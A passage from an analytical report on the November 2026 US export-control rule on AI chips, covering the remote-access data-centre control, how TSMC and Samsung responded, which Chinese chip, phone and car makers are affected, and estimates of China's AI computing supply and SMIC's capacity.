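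$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758,$$

or about 95 servers with eight chips each.

The control on data centres depends on where their customers have their headquarters. This makes it much broader than described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which says it covers data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. A data centre in Japan or Norway is covered if it rents enough chips to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. A data centre in Virginia seems not to be covered, since moving chips within the United States is not an export.

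The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several connected buildings. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators, but it would have trouble using them together to train one large model.

The control also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were serving such customers before 19 November must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The agencies can take 90 days to decide on an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not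 have an answer in time.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption is hard to enforce because a customer can use the same H200s to recommend videos and to train a language model, so somebody has to check what the customer is running.

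Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements that let Chinese companies use data centres remotely. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion could cite it in response.

### What a foundry has to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including the customers' direct and indirect ownership, to comply with the data-centre control.

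The licence requirement depends on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, but foundries have to ask for other details to identify that parent. Suppose three investment companies each own 20% of a chip designer in Tokyo. None of them looks like a parent, but if one Shanghai group owns all three, it holds 60% of the designer and is probably its ultimate parent. A foundry that asked only for the name of the majority shareholder would miss this. A group can also control a company without holding shares, for instance through a right to appoint directors.

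Finding out who will use the chips is harder. A foundry sells to a designer, which may sell to a server maker, which sells to a data centre, which rents to the company that BIS is worried about. TSMC can investigate the designer but will often know nothing about the company renting from the data centre. It cannot just avoid asking, because US export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

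The control is most likely to affect a foundry directly when the chip's designer also runs the data centre. If a Japanese cloud company designs its own AI processor and TSMC knows that a Chinese customer will rent a thousand of them, each as powerful as an H200, TSMC now needs a licence to deliver the chips to Japan. The presumption can make TSMC classify an ordinary car chip as a data-centre chip, but that doesn't mean TSMC knows that anybody will put it in a data centre.

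### Where a 3A090.a chip needs a licence now

The AI Diffusion Rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement that varied by tier of country. It also added the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, to the control list. BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months.

BIS has now removed most of it, including the entry for model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. Many deliveries of 3A090.a chips from Taiwan are therefore still subject to US law but no longer need a licence, even formally.

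The table compares the licence requirements of October 2023 with the present ones. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for all of these destinations, subject to exceptions.

| Who receives the 3A090.a chips | October 2023 rules | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Japanese company in Japan | No licence | No licence |
| A Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | No licence | Licence |
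| An American company's subsidiary in Malaysia | No licence | No licence, if BIS receives the required reports |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Licence | Licence |
| A Japanese data centre that will rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence, if the supplier knows |

The rule introduces a licence requirement for Malaysia because it is one of five added countries where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The others are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

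The new requirement can also affect where a foundry sends chips for packaging. TSMC should be able to send Nvidia's dies to a packaging company in Penang, Malaysia, under the manufacturing exception, because Nvidia is an approved designer. The exception does not cover a Singapore start-up without that status, so TSMC would need a licence to send the start-up's dies to Penang, though not to a packaging company in Taiwan. TSMC might not need a licence to send them to an American-owned plant in Penang, if BIS counts the plant as the chips' destination rather than a stop on the way.

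Before adding a country to the five, the Secretary of Commerce must consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system, which would affect their trade well beyond chips.

### The May 2026 guidance

In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS had already confirmed that AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that trade lawyers considered this more a clarification than a new restriction.

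BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated 17 June, says in reply to one company that the guidance covers not only chips and computers listed as such, but also products listed elsewhere that contain the same chips. For instance, a server that encrypts data can fall under an entry for encryption products.

The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that wanted to own AI chips abroad, but not with those that rented them. According to Liu, Chinese technology companies had already turned to data centres in South-East Asia for the computing power to train their models. The November rule deals with renting.

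### Why that week?

BIS's stated reasons explain what the rule does better than why it was issued in November 2026. BIS argues that companies from countries of concern could use rented chips to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Companies had also been waiting since May 2025 for BIS's replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress was pressing for similar measures. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for AI chips going to China or require the Commerce Department to track such chips.

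None of this required BIS to act on 16 November. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. US officials suspect the former executive of spying for China and Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department had started investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's authorities the following month, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The resignation started a dispute inside the government over why the department had not restricted exports to Megaspeed sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department had acted late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with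 China.

In its press release, BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an odd thing for BIS to point out, because it normally writes its own export rules. The statement fits what CNN's sources said, according to an agency report, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Commerce Department, which now has to enforce the restrictions, had resisted them for some time, the sources said, while Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for them.

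The press went further in explaining the timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling to show it is cracking down". Both are inferences, though the first is plausible. Officials are unlikely to have written a 132-page rule from scratch in the few days after Huang resigned. Probably a draft already existed and the scandal weakened the people who were delaying it.

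The scandal is a much weaker explanation for the foundry amendments. Megaspeed bought finished Nvidia processors, and Nvidia is an approved designer, so closing the foundry and packager routes would not have affected Megaspeed. BIS says it made these amendments because the government needs oversight of companies that use foundries in third countries. It may simply have added them to a rule it was going to publish anyway.

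Reuters also points to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, due in Shenzhen on 19 November, and notes that Trump often takes or threatens punitive action on technology before such meetings. There is little evidence that he wanted the rule as leverage this time. On the day BIS released it, he told reporters that relations with China were very good. A threat also usually gives more leverage before it is carried out, and this rule took effect on the day of the planned meeting.

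### China's response

Chinese officials objected within a day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction (the use of American law against companies in other countries), according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). It also said the rule went against understandings between the two governments.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. After the May guidance, the ministry had urged Washington to correct its practices but did not threaten countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

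Neither ministry named a countermeasure on 17 November. A senior official told CNN that some US officials had expected Beijing to wait until Trump had left China before responding.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's government avoided a confrontation. Its trade and digital ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Tham's *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials carry out checks in Singapore.

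Wong also argued that sales figures overstate Singapore's role. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue to Singapore, but companies there used only about 1% of the chips, according to 2025 statistics. Most of the rest went straight from the factory to other countries. If a Singapore company buys a chip but has it delivered to Japan, a licence requirement based on destination does not cover it, though the headquarters test and the data-centre control still might.

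On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singapore users to keep "trusted access" to American technology.

Malaysia has more at stake in the data-centre control because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply and the government would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. He wanted the United States to explain the rules on licences and on providing services to third parties. He also said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants of its data centres had illegally reexported chips.

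*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that a week later, the Malaysian government was preparing an advisory to data centres after the United States targeted entities in Malaysia. The article cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba. An arrangement like that would now need a licence if the chips exceeded the threshold, unless Alibaba used them only for recommendations.

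Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was firmer about chip production. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition requiring American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept limits on companies from China or elsewhere that want to make chips in Malaysia for their own markets.

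The new licence requirement covers AI chips going to Malaysia. That does not match the condition he described, so he may have been referring to separate negotiations. Malaysia can decide which factories to allow, but a Chinese-owned foundry there that used American tools to make 16 nm logic chips for a designer in Shanghai would face the same presumption as TSMC.

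## What did TSMC and Samsung do, and which customers are affected?

Neither company has said much in public. TSMC told Reuters on 20 November that it would comply with the new rules "as applicable" and that it does not comment on market rumours. It gave Taiwanese media much the same answer, according to the broadcaster 三立新聞網's report *16米以下製程訂單暫停輸中？*. Faisal notes that neither TSMC nor Samsung has confirmed which products it is holding back. Almost everything else reported about their response comes from unnamed people or from customers talking about their own chips.

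### The first three weeks

TSMC had done something similar before. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025) cites Chinese media reports that TSMC would stop shipping chips at 16/14 nm and below to many Chinese designers from 31 January 2025, unless an approved company packaged and certified them. Many designers remained TSMC customers by moving their packaging orders to approved companies, an option they did not have in November 2026.

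The Financial Times reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung were pausing some deliveries to Chinese customers. 박's summary of that report names two of Samsung's customers, Kunlun (Baidu's AI chip unit) and ByteDance (TikTok's parent company). According to the summary, Samsung had not stopped all chips for them, and nobody had confirmed the scale of the pause. Seoul Economic Daily, cited by Faisal, reported that Samsung had halted shipments to both. 박's more cautious account is probably safer to rely on.

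Reuters published the most detailed account of TSMC's response on 20 November. Its two sources described the halt at 16 nm and below, as well as written guidance they had reviewed. Under that guidance, TSMC would generally limit affected Chinese designers to 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. It would also examine more closely where customers operate, who their parents and major shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips are shipped. These checks extend to orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia.

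Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also put shipments to several non-Chinese chip developers on hold while it reviewed whether they complied. Some of these may be designers in Singapore or Malaysia, which, like Chinese companies, lost the foundry and packager routes. Others may have owners that TSMC had not yet traced, since the rule depends on ownership and BIS gave foundries three days' notice of it. If so, a designer in Germany with no parent in a listed place should get its chips once TSMC finishes checking.

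According to Faisal, goods already in transit can proceed under the old terms until Monday 21 December. The deadline is presumably a Monday because the thirtieth day falls on a Saturday.

By early December, TSMC and Samsung had suspended some Chinese customers' advanced car-chip projects, according to several people in the car supply chain cited by 李 (2026) in *芯片管制收紧， 汽车智驾可能成为第一批受害者*, an article from the Chinese business outlet LatePost. The projects included chips still in development, as well as chips in trial production, packaging or testing.

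### Where TSMC is stricter than the rule

TSMC's halt at 16 nm and below mostly follows from the rule, but some of its other conditions do not.

| TSMC's guidance or practice, as reported | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Halt affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customer has a licence | A licence to ship the chips, but not to make them |
| Accept 28 and 40 nm orders only without HBM | No presumption for planar chips, with or without HBM |
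| Accept 28 and 40 nm orders only without advanced packaging | No such condition |
| Look into major shareholders | The location of the ultimate parent's headquarters decides |
| Hold some non-Chinese customers' chips during checks | No licence for most destinations unless the customer has a parent in Macau or a D:5 country |

The condition about HBM is the clearest case. A 28 nm chip with HBM needs a licence as an advanced AI chip only if it meets the performance limits in 3A090, which would be very hard at that node. It would not trigger Red Flag 19 either, because that applies only above 50 billion transistors. At the density of Nvidia's 28 nm M40, the largest die that a standard lithography machine can print has about

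$$858 \times 13 \text{ million} \approx 11 \text{ billion}$$

transistors, so a package would need five of them to pass 50 billion.

TSMC loses little by being strict here, because hardly any ordinary 28 nm chip uses HBM. A designer who asks for HBM is probably building an AI processor. After the Huawei case, TSMC has good reason to turn down a small order that could cause trouble later.

Stopping work on unfinished chips also makes commercial sense, because no other customer could use wafers made for a Shenzhen company if BIS refused the licence. But a delay in trial production will make the designer's chip late to market, even if the licence comes quickly.

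Checking shareholders goes further than the legal test, but not as far as it may seem, because a foundry often needs the shareholders' names to identify a customer's ultimate parent. TSMC would exceed the rule only if it refused a customer over a minority Chinese stake, and Reuters does not report that it has.

The presumption does not cover TSMC's 22 nm process, a refinement of its 28 nm process that also uses planar transistors, but Reuters' account of the guidance mentions only 28 and 40 nm. The sources may have left out 22 nm, or TSMC may treat it as part of the 28 nm family.

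### What kinds of chips are involved?

The table gives examples of chips that Chinese companies have designed at 16/14 nm or below. Foundries may still be shipping some of them. The figures come from the companies, and TPP is calculated from the advertised speed on 8-bit numbers. TPP would be lower for any chip whose advertised speed assumes sparsity.

| Chip | Use | Process | Transistors (billions) | Approximate TPP |
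|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Kunlun, first generation | Data centres | 14 nm | Not published | 2,080 |
| Baidu Kunlun II | Data centres | 7 nm | Not published | 2,050 |
| Xiaomi XRING O1 | Phones | 3 nm | 19 | 350 |
| NIO Shenji NX9031 | Cars | 5 nm | More than 50 | Not published |
| Horizon Journey 6P | Cars | 7 nm | 37 | 4,480 |
| Black Sesame A1000 | Cars | 16 nm | Not published | 460 |

The two chips with the most transistors are for cars, not data centres. They have so many because a processor that drives a car handles many camera images at once and contains a lot of circuitry besides the part that runs neural networks. Both chips have too many transistors to qualify for the foundry and packager routes, so they did not lose those routes under the November 2026 rule. The rule changed more for companies that had kept their chips under 30 billion transistors. A chip industry source told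 李 that companies that had designed right up to that limit were now in trouble.

### AI chip designers

The rule mainly targets companies that design data-centre processors. Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip, which has HBM and a TPP close to that of Nvidia's V100, which is good for a 14 nm chip. TSMC later made Kunlun chips too. In November 2024, when the Commerce Department restricted TSMC by letter, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI processors* listed Baidu and Alibaba among the companies whose AI processors TSMC was making. If the Financial Times is right that Kunlun was a Samsung customer in 2026, Baidu may have moved some of its work to Samsung after that letter.

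The reports identify ByteDance as a Samsung customer but do not name its chip, so public information is not enough to judge whether the chip would actually fall under 3A090.a.

A separate source with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify how the designers' orders worked. *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin (财新网), also reports that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using Samsung's and TSMC's supply chains.

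This is surprising after the 2024 letter on 7 nm AI chips. The remaining chips may have been outside the letter's terms, with few enough transistors for an approved packaging company to release them, but none of the reports establishes that. Another possible explanation is that the chips were falsely described.

Some Chinese AI chip companies did not depend on foreign foundries by then. Several had moved orders to Chinese foundries in recent years, or made chips both in China and abroad, according to 李. A senior manager at one of them said the company had stopped counting on luck when the Biden administration set a threshold of 30 billion transistors.

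### Phone makers

The Financial Times names Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo as phone brands that use processors made by TSMC. Most of those processors are designed by Qualcomm or MediaTek, which are both approved designers, so the phone makers can still buy them.

Xiaomi is the most exposed because it also designs its own main processors. Its XRING O1 has a die of 109 square millimetres. With a density of about 215 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 3 nm process, BIS's formula gives

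$$109 \times 215 \text{ million} \approx 23.4 \text{ billion},$$

which is more than the 19 billion that Xiaomi advertises but still below the limit. Its AI circuits have a TPP of about 350, less than a quarter of the lowest threshold in 3A090.a. Until November 2026, TSMC or an approved packaging company could therefore have released it without difficulty.

Accounts differ on what has happened to Xiaomi's chips since. In November, すまほん!!'s *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026), from a Japanese phone news site, asked whether Xiaomi's newer XRING O3 processor was at risk because such chips now need US permission. 快科技's *BIS收紧芯片管制！博主：已发布芯片影响不大* (2026) cited a more optimistic Chinese technology blogger, who said that chips already on the market had been through the approval process, so TSMC and Samsung could keep making them, and that only new designs would face an extra step.

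That would cover both the O1, introduced in Xiaomi's 15S Pro phone, and the O3, used in its 18 Fold. But the blogger offered no evidence that either was approved, and 李 reported the same day that the industry was still waiting to see whether Xiaomi's 3 nm chip would pass. Being on sale also does not exempt a chip from the presumption. A released chip is in a better position only if BIS has reviewed it or Xiaomi has built up enough stock.

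Oppo closed its chip design business in 2023, so its phones use chips designed by other companies. Vivo has designed image-processing chips, including one at 6 nm, that work alongside a main processor it buys. Losing a chip like that would affect a phone's camera, but Vivo could still build the phone.

The rule can also affect phone makers that have never designed a chip, if they buy from a Chinese supplier. Unisoc of Shanghai designs processors for cheaper phones, and TSMC has made some of them at 6 nm. A phone maker that buys one of those processors would have to wait for a US decision on it.

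### Car chips

The effects so far are clearest in the car industry. The Chinese electric car makers NIO, XPeng and Li Auto all use self-designed 5 nm chips for automated driving, according to 李. Horizon Robotics and Black Sesame, which sell such chips to car makers, use 7 nm for their main advanced products. Apart from Huawei, the newer car brands that design their own chips all rely on TSMC or Samsung to make them.

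Most of these chips are below the American performance limits, though not always by much. Horizon's Journey 6P reaches 560 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

$$\text{TPP} = 560 \times 8 = 4{,}480,$$

which is 93% of the 4,800 limit. XPeng advertises more than 2,200 trillion operations per second for a car with three of its Turing chips. That is about 730 trillion per chip, or a TPP of almost 5,900, unless the figure assumes sparsity, as figures for car chips often do. One industry source told 李 that chips with moderate computing power and a record of volume production would find it easier to prove their civilian use than products with heavily advertised computing power.

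Some of these companies had already gone to BIS. A company can ask BIS for an official classification (CCATS), which determines which control list entry covers a product. NIO's chief executive, Li Bin, said in early December that the company's Shenji chip had a CCATS and that production could continue as normal. Black Sesame said earlier in 2026 that its A2000 chip had completed reviews by the US Commerce and Defense departments.

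The January 2025 rule does not list an official classification among its three routes. But if BIS has found that a chip is outside 3A090.a, a foundry has better evidence than any attestation. NIO's statement suggests that its foundry agrees, and an official classification could be the best option for a Chinese designer whose chip is below the limits. According to foundry and supply-chain sources, each approval covers a specific model, so a company needs a new one for its next chip.

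Other companies had worked with an approved foreign designer instead. Investors and supply-chain sources told 李 that these joint projects might now have to wait for BIS as well.

Horizon's founder, Yu Kai, wrote on 1 December that reviews of some of the company's chips were nearly complete, while applications for others were still under way. He said stocks would last four months for some chips and six for others, and that some chips were still shipping. According to 李, Morgan Stanley believed that the chips that make up about 90% of Horizon's shipments had passed the substantive part of the review and were waiting only for a formal ruling. Some of Horizon's customers were still worried about supply.

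Whether a car maker runs out of chips depends on three periods, all from 李's sources:

- Car companies usually hold enough chips for four to six months.
- Moving a car to a different chip takes seven to eight months on average.
- A BIS review has typically taken 8 to 12 months.

If deliveries stopped on 19 November and the supplier applied that day, the car maker would go without chips for two to eight months. If the car maker began switching to another chip at once, the gap would be one to four months. This helps explain why several car makers have asked a leading supplier to assess switching to Qualcomm, Nvidia or a Chinese chip that already has approval. A driving-chip company that applied for its two main products in July 2026 is better placed, because at the usual pace it would get an answer between March and July 2027.

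Applications may now take longer than usual. One car-chip specialist estimated that more than 100 companies were waiting with over 300 chips, compared with only a handful of applicants in earlier years. Bloomberg reported in April that fewer than ten people at BIS handled such applications, and some in the industry feared a two-year wait.

Such delays may affect older car chips more than their importance would suggest. Black Sesame's A1000 and Horizon's Journey 3 both use a 16 nm process. The Journey 3 performs 5 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 40, less than 1% of the 4,800 limit. It would still need the same kind of review as a chip 100 times as powerful.

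### Televisions and other electronics

Morales lists television, phone and car chips as products at risk. Amlogic of Shanghai designs processors for televisions and set-top boxes, some at 12 nm and some at 6 nm. These chips mainly decode video and run apps, and their total processing performance (TPP) is far below the thresholds. A television maker can buy comparable processors from approved designers such as MediaTek or Realtek.

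The companies have not published transistor counts for most television chips, but the counts would no longer help. A television-chip designer may find a long BIS review harder to justify than a car-chip company would. Television chips sell for much less than driving processors, and new models come out often, so a chip could be out of date before BIS finished reviewing it.

### Packaging companies

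Wccftech's *TSMC To Restrict Orders Below 16nm From China* reported at the time that approved packaging companies gained business from Chinese designers under the January 2025 rule. The November 2026 rule removes those designers' reason for choosing these companies.

In the short run, these companies receive fewer wafers. They may also be holding chips they cannot deliver, since 李's sources say some projects have stopped at packaging or testing. Later, they could lose some customers permanently. If a chip has a BIS licence or classification, its designer no longer needs an approved company to vouch for the transistor count and might choose a cheaper company if the licence terms allow it.

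In South Korea, there is reported concern about both Samsung's foundry and the smaller packaging and testing firms on the approved list. The smaller firms' direct exposure is probably modest. LB Semicon and Steco do much of their business in display driver chips, which are usually made on older planar processes outside the presumption. Doosan Tesna, mainly a testing company, gets much of its work from Samsung, so it would lose business if Samsung's foundry did.

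### How much revenue is at stake?

No report gives the value of the orders that either foundry has paused. In early 2025, Wccftech cited an estimate that 16 nm chips brought in less than 10% of TSMC's revenue. That figure is a poor measure of TSMC's exposure because it includes customers from every country and leaves out the smaller nodes, where Chinese designers place some of their most expensive orders.

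TSMC's own accounts allow a better estimate. In 2024, companies with headquarters in China provided about 11% of its revenue. That year, about 77% of its wafer revenue from all customers came from 16 nm and below. If Chinese customers had bought the same mix of chips as everyone else, the share at risk would have been

$$0.11 \times 0.77 \approx 8.5\%.$$

The true figure is probably lower. Chinese customers are likely to buy more of the older chips than Apple or Nvidia do, and sales of AI chips to American companies have grown quickly since 2024. Some of the chips are also already approved. TSMC should find other buyers for much of the capacity on its newest lines, although the 16 nm lines may be harder to fill.

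Samsung does not report its foundry's revenue separately, so a rough calculation like this one is not possible for Samsung. Its foundry is far smaller than TSMC's and has had more trouble attracting large customers. Losing Baidu and ByteDance could therefore hurt it more, relative to its size, than losing any single Chinese customer would hurt TSMC.

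## Will the rule reduce China's supply of AI chips?

Closing the foundry and packager routes will probably reduce China's AI computing power by a few per cent. Almost all of the loss will fall on designers other than Huawei, which is on the Entity List and could not use those routes anyway. The rule's separate control on data centres could matter more, because Chinese companies get more computing power from renting chips abroad than from any other single source.

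### Where China's computing power comes from

The most complete public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It converts chips of very different power into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one, because it has the same processor die. The count runs to about the end of 2025:

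| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Effect of the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Suppliers need a licence above the threshold |
| Chinese designs, wherever made | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Foundry and packager routes closed |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | No direct change |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Licence needed for five more countries |

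The total is about 2.8 million chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article at ChinaTalk estimated how many chips China's AI models would need and reached almost the same number. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demand estimate depends on the assumption that about 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. Changing that share by one percentage point changes the estimate by roughly 186,000 chips.

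According to a Chinese government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure refers to 16-bit numbers, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, which is reasonably close to the total of 1.8 million from ChinaTalk's three sources inside China.

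Smuggling is the hardest source of chips to measure. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest a large flow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

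Supply shifted towards Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as all the Chinese designs in the table, but less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to about zero, Tom's Hardware reported, partly because Chinese buyers were under pressure to choose domestic chips.

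### How much did the closed route supply?

No reliable figure exists. BIS has not published one, and the source who told Reuters that some Chinese AI designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process gave no quantities. But it is possible to calculate an upper limit.

The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million AI chips from Chinese companies in 2025, of which Huawei shipped about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware. That leaves 838,000 from everybody else. In ChinaTalk's count, the average chip from a Chinese designer other than Huawei has 17% of an H100's computing power, so these chips were worth about

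$$838{,}000 \times 0.17 \approx 142{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}.$$

The closed route must have supplied less than this, probably much less, because Chinese foundries made many of these chips. Alibaba and Baidu are the two designers best known for using foreign foundries. By the end of 2025, they had shipped AI chips totaling 96,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count, or about 3% of China's total. Some of those chips were shipped before the route existed.

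The upper limit for 2026 is higher. Tom's Hardware cites a TrendForce projection that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% this year. If the smaller designers' supply grew at that rate, it would reach about 227,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Huawei's output.

Neither calculation would include chips that a foundry made under a false description and that then reached a buyer nobody was counting. Both could also omit chips that a company designs for its own data centres, as ByteDance may be doing.

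These quantities are small compared with what the US government could license. If BIS approved 142,000 H200s for China, they would replace a year's supply through the closed route at its 2025 ceiling. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that argues for keeping the controls, notes that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the chip Nvidia was previously allowed to sell there.

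### From wafers to chips

A designer that can no longer use TSMC will look first to SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints the finest layers of its chips in several passes with older ones, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made equivalents of the advanced machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next processors will use.

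The number of chips that come out of a wafer depends heavily on the size of the die. For a wafer of diameter $d$ and a die of area $A$, a common approximation is

$$\text{complete dies} \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}.$$

The second term removes the partial dies around the edge. If defects fall at random with density $D$, the share of dies without one is

$$\text{yield} = e^{-AD}.$$

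SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips function. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and the same density gives these results on a 300 mm wafer:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Complete dies | Yield | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Largest 7 nm die under the 30 billion limit | 333 | 176 | 42% | 74 |
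| Ascend 950 (uses two) | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C (uses two) | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |

Huawei's decision to shrink its dies makes sense on these figures. If 80% of packages survive assembly, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, one wafer gives

$$\frac{50}{2} \times 0.8 = 20$$

finished Ascend 950s, but fewer than six of the older 910C.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, its latest AI chips, in 2026. If each wafer yields 20 of them, Huawei will need around 4,500 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Even if each wafer yielded only 10 Ascend 950s, Huawei would need only about 15% of the 2026 capacity to make them.

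People closer to the smaller designers, by contrast, point to SMIC's limited capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call it a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43% and that of Cambricon, another AI chip designer, at 11%.

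Both accounts can be true. SMIC's advanced lines also make phone and server processors, which Huawei needs in large numbers. SMIC could therefore have enough wafers in principle for the country's AI chips and still have none to spare for low-priority customers. SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated the capacity, since its figures are forecasts.

Suppose all of the 142,000 H100-equivalents had come through the closed route, as 333 mm² chips with a TPP of 1,590, the most an honest designer could get. Each chip is equivalent to a tenth of an H100, so replacing them would take 1.42 million chips. SMIC could make about 59 per wafer after packaging losses, so it would need about 24,000 wafers a year, or 2,000 a month. That is about 3% of the forecast capacity. SMIC is also unlikely to hold its Chinese customers to an American transistor limit, so they could order more powerful chips.

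Moving a design to SMIC could easily take more than a year, though, as any change of manufacturing process can. Until then, the designers would have little to sell beyond their inventory and the chips they already make in China.

Phone companies could end up competing for the wafers used to make AI chips. Xiaomi's 3 nm phone processor would grow from 109 to roughly 207 square millimetres at SMIC's density. With the same defect density, SMIC would get about 170 working dies from a wafer, so ten million phones a year would take nearly 5,000 wafers a month, slightly more than all of Huawei's Ascend 950s need. Xiaomi might not accept a larger chip that uses more power, but if phone designers did move to SMIC, they could indirectly reduce China's supply of AI chips.

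### The shortage of memory

HBM is the harder part to replace. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026. After that, they will depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, chiefly the memory maker CXMT.

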